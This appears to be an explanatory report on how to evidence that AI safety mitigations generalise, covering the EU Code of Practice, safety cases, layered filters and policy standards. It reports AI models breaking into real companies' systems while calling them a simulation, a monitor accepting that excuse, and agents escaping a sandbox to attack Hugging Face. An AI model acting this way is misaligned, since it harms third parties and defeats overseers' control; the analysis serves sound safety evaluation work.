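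Anthropic at first accepted the same explanation, reporting in July that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later withdrew this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions a test also relies on the model's own statements.

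Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning described something in the situation as fake, which was true in the simulation. The simulation therefore can't show whether the newer models would be safer in real use than in these runs, or would use the idea of a simulation as an excuse there too, as Mythos 5 seems to have done on the real internet.

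Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no indication of behaviour this severe. None had included a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain.

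## What evidence should a claim of generalisability rest on?

Anthropic revised its risk estimate only after its models had broken into real companies' systems, but a developer usually has to decide before release whether its mitigations will hold. In Europe, the main official guidance on the evidence for that decision is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so a bank that uses one of those models has no duties under it.

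### The EU Code of Practice

Signatories to the Code commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code defines internal validity as results that are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of faults in method. Its glossary gives 11 examples of how to show this, such as using large enough samples, controlling for confounding variables and keeping test data out of training.

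External validity means that the results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. The glossary gives only three examples: documenting the test environment, documenting how it differs from the real world, and testing in diverse environments. Only the third provides evidence from other settings. A developer could do the other two by writing "tested only in English chat", the same weakness as in NIST's MEASURE 2.5. The Code sets no minimum number of settings and no limit on how far a test may differ from real use.

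Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This helps catch mistakes, but if a test leaves out long chats, everyone who repeats it will leave them out too.

An appendix on testing is more demanding: signatories must test with the tools and scaffolds that customers will probably use, and match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also test a mitigation more thoroughly the more the release decision depends on it. A simple test of a filter may be enough if the model lacks the information to help anyone make a weapon, but not if the filter is the only thing that makes the release acceptable.

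The Code also lets a signatory rely on evidence from an earlier model. The signatory can skip independent outside evaluation of a given risk if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from immaterial differences. There must be no other known difference, for example in tools or mitigations, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

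This makes sense for capabilities, because a model that knows less biology than its predecessor will probably be less useful to someone making a pathogen, but it is much weaker for mitigations. A low biology score is not evidence that the model's refusals still work when requests are translated, and a developer that has never tested them in Swahili will know of no difference in that language. A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

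### Results before and after mitigation

To calculate a mitigation's effect, a reader needs the rate of harm with and without it, in the same setting and on the same measure. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) reviewed what AI companies had published about models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI gave both pre- and post-mitigation results for o1. Anthropic gave only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google gave only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Alibaba published basic post-mitigation results for Qwen-2.5, Meta made only a vague statement about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. Companies may report more now.

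Bowen and colleagues also tested four models on chemistry questions related to weapons, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

Anyone who got past o1's safeguards would probably learn more than they would from Gemini 1.5 Pro, because o1 can give more knowledgeable answers. Comparing only compliance leaves out this difference and makes the two models look about equally safe.

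The table still doesn't show the effect of any safeguard, because its two columns measure different things. The researchers had no access to the models without their safeguards, so they couldn't tell how often o1 would have complied without safety training.

Harm rates measured only after mitigation are also a poor guide to whether an effect carries over. Suppose a company reports that with its filter on, 0.5% of chat answers and 1% of a coding agent's actions are harmful. Whether the filter works as well on the agent depends on the rates without it. If those were 2% in chat and 20% for the agent, the filter prevents 75% of harmful answers and 95% of harmful actions. If the agent's rate was 1.1%, the filter prevents only 9% of its harmful actions.

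The European Commission's Code requires developers to compare a model's risk with mitigations in place to its risk when testers have done their best to draw out its full capabilities. Developers must also give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest mitigations. But the full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

### Measured and judged effectiveness

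Many mitigations have no before-and-after figures, so policymakers rely on expert opinion instead. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) approached 303 experts, of whom 76 took part, and asked whether each of 27 mitigations would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

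Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of experts agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The figures were 62% to 87% for outside audits before release and 51% to 84% for filtering inputs and outputs. These figures don't measure how much harm a mitigation would prevent. Experts who agree that a filter works may expect it to prevent a tenth of the harm or nearly all of it.

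Survey participants had to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. Their answers therefore apply to an ideal setting, without many of the differences that make a mitigation work in one company and fail in another, such as whether anyone reads the alerts. Only 7.9% of participants worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of the people approached, so the survey may have missed practical problems. Only 12 participants specialised in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the ratings for those risks came from experts in every field.

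Experts can also be wrong about their own field, as they were when they predicted the results of the virus trial. But nobody is likely to run a randomised trial of whistleblower protections, which 66% to 75% of Uuk and colleagues' participants thought effective. Expert judgement is a reasonable basis for deciding what to try first, as long as nobody presents it as a measured effect.

### A safety case for a filter on a coding agent

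A developer can combine measurements and judgements in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Other safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

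A safety case handles generalisation by limiting its claim to stated settings. It sets out the evidence, the assumptions that connect the evidence to those settings, and the conditions that would invalidate the claim.

Suppose the company with the English chat assistant wants to use its output filter on a coding agent. The filter would read each command before the agent runs it. Some of the evidence from chat would still be useful.

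| Evidence from the chat product | Use for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| The filter always gives the same text the same score | Carries over while the software stays the same |
| It catches 75% of harmful answers | At best carries over to the agent's written explanations. Test again on commands |
| It wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers | Measure again on harmless code |
| Without it, 2% of answers are harmful | Measure again, running the agent without the filter in an isolated copy of a project |
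| Testers found three ways past it | Assume that they still work |
| Users rephrase requests that it blocks | Find out what the agent does when the filter blocks it |

Evidence that a mitigation fails in one setting is more likely to hold in other settings than evidence that it works. An attack that got past a filter in chat will probably get past it in other settings too, but an attack that the filter blocked in chat may succeed if the attacker can spread the code over several files.

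False alarms also matter more for the agent. If the filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, and these errors were independent, it would interrupt 87% of harmless 200-command sessions (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The company would probably need a different threshold, and would then have to measure the share of harm the filter catches at that threshold.

Suppose it sets a new threshold and runs 1,000 test sessions without the filter and 1,000 with it. Harm occurs in 50 sessions without the filter and 10 with it, a reduction of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 90%. The safety case might then be:

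| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter prevents at least 60% of harmful sessions, and fewer than 2% of sessions remain harmful |
| Scope | This version of the agent, with English instructions, ordinary users and no internet access |
| Evidence | The 2,000 test sessions, with people checking a sample of the harm labels |
| Assumptions | The test tasks resemble customers' tasks, and the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use |
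| Void if | The company changes the model, tools or threshold, users find a reliable way past the filter, or a serious incident occurs |

The claim doesn't cover attackers who know how the filter works, because the company hasn't done any adaptive testing on the agent. Replaying real sessions, as in deployment simulation, would help check the assumptions.

How much the company has to retest depends on what changed. If only the threshold changes, the company can apply the new one to stored commands, then run a smaller test of how the agent reacts to being blocked. If the agent gets internet access, the company needs new tasks that use the internet. A new model may do more or less harm without the filter, so the company has to repeat both halves of the test.

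The European Commission's Code similarly requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for a release would no longer hold, and to update it if one of them occurs. Other grounds for an update include further training, new tools, changes in how people use the model, and serious incidents involving the model or a similar one. If the developer makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

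It isn't always clear who should write the safety case. The proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* covers developers of frontier systems but not companies that build products on them. If one of those companies built the coding agent, the frontier developer would have the filter's test results and that company would know the tools and the users, so neither could write the case alone.

### Safety cases for training

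Developers also need safeguards while they are still training a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI says that having this documentation amount to a safety case is an aspiration.

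The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and decide what rate of recognition would block progress. Developers should also have models from the current run attack the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so meeting them would not show that the finished model was safe to release.

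Generalisation is especially difficult during training because the model keeps changing, so a sandbox that contained last week's version may not contain next week's. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs, but applying those results to the largest run was still an extrapolation. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

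The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thinks fully carrying it out would greatly improve on current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A safety case can cover only the hazards its writers thought of. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the case had missed serious dangers. Many of the people involved had already assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

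Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. The problem is probably worse for AI than for aircraft, since a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. A safety case based on Anthropic's pre-release tests would have missed the behaviour that Anthropic found in its July search.

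Defenders of safety cases can reply that developers would overlook the same hazards without one, and outsiders would have no document in which to notice the gap. That is a good reason to write a safety case and pay someone independent to look for flaws in it, but not to treat the finished case as proof. The European Commission's Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and a safety margin in case people get round the mitigations, but nobody knows how large a margin an unknown hazard needs.

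### Several layers of protection

Developers also use several layers of protection, so that one can stop harm that another misses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings and assesses whether its protections are sufficient together.

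Two layers give more assurance than one only if the second catches some of what the first misses. The chance that both fail is

P(A fails and B fails) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. If they always fail on the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second layer adds nothing. Fewer than 1% could get past both if the second layer was designed to catch what the first misses.

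Suppose each of two filters misses 2% of plainly worded attacks and 82% of attacks written in code words. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of attack, they are correlated overall.

| Share of attacks in code words | Each filter misses | Multiplying the miss rates gives | Both filters actually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 42% | 17.6% | 33.6% |

When 10% of attacks use code words, the second filter misses 10% of all attacks but 68% of those that got past the first. When half of attacks use code words, about a third of all attacks get past both filters. In both settings, multiplying the two filters' miss rates underestimates the share of attacks that get past both.

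AI safeguards often fail for the same reasons. Two filters may have been trained on the same examples. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can accept the model's mistake, as Anthropic's monitor did when Mythos 5 described real systems as a simulation. A filter and a restriction on which customers get access are less likely to fail together, because fooling the filter doesn't help anyone pass an identity check. To measure how much a second safeguard adds, testers should try it on the attacks that beat the first, and repeat the test in each setting where the mix of attacks may differ.

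### How much evidence should policy require?

Regulators often have to act before tests like these exist. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that evidence is indispensable but warns that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to neglect some risks. It adds that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

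Casper's side can add that AI companies hold much of the missing evidence, and that a regulator who must prove a safeguard is needed before demanding the data may never get it. Bommasani's side can reply that its position already includes rules that produce evidence, so it isn't a call to wait. It can also point out that requiring an untested mitigation has drawbacks. If a filter fails on coding agents, a law requiring it there would interrupt programmers and might lead people to think the problem was solved.

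Much depends on whether evidence will arrive without regulation, and whether a government can drop a rule that fails. Suppose a mitigation costs €10 million a year and has a 20% chance of working, in which case it prevents €100 million of harm a year. Over ten years, the expected net benefits are:

| Policy | If a year settles whether it works | If no evidence ever arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Require it now, and drop it if it fails | €172 million | €100 million |
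| Require it now for all ten years | €100 million | €100 million |
| Wait for evidence | €162 million | €0 |

A rule that the government can repeal is better than waiting, whether or not the evidence comes. Waiting is better than a permanent rule, provided that the evidence comes. These figures are invented, and the order could reverse if the mitigation were less likely to work or did harm of its own. But they suggest that limited evidence is enough to justify duties such as reporting results before and after mitigation, which are fairly cheap, easy to reverse and produce evidence. A permanent requirement to use one filter in every product needs much stronger evidence, from many kinds of product.

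Regulators can also move the burden of proof to developers. The European Commission's Code endorses precaution where the data don't yet allow a complete risk assessment, and signatories have to justify each release. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold that would require its developer to show new evidence.
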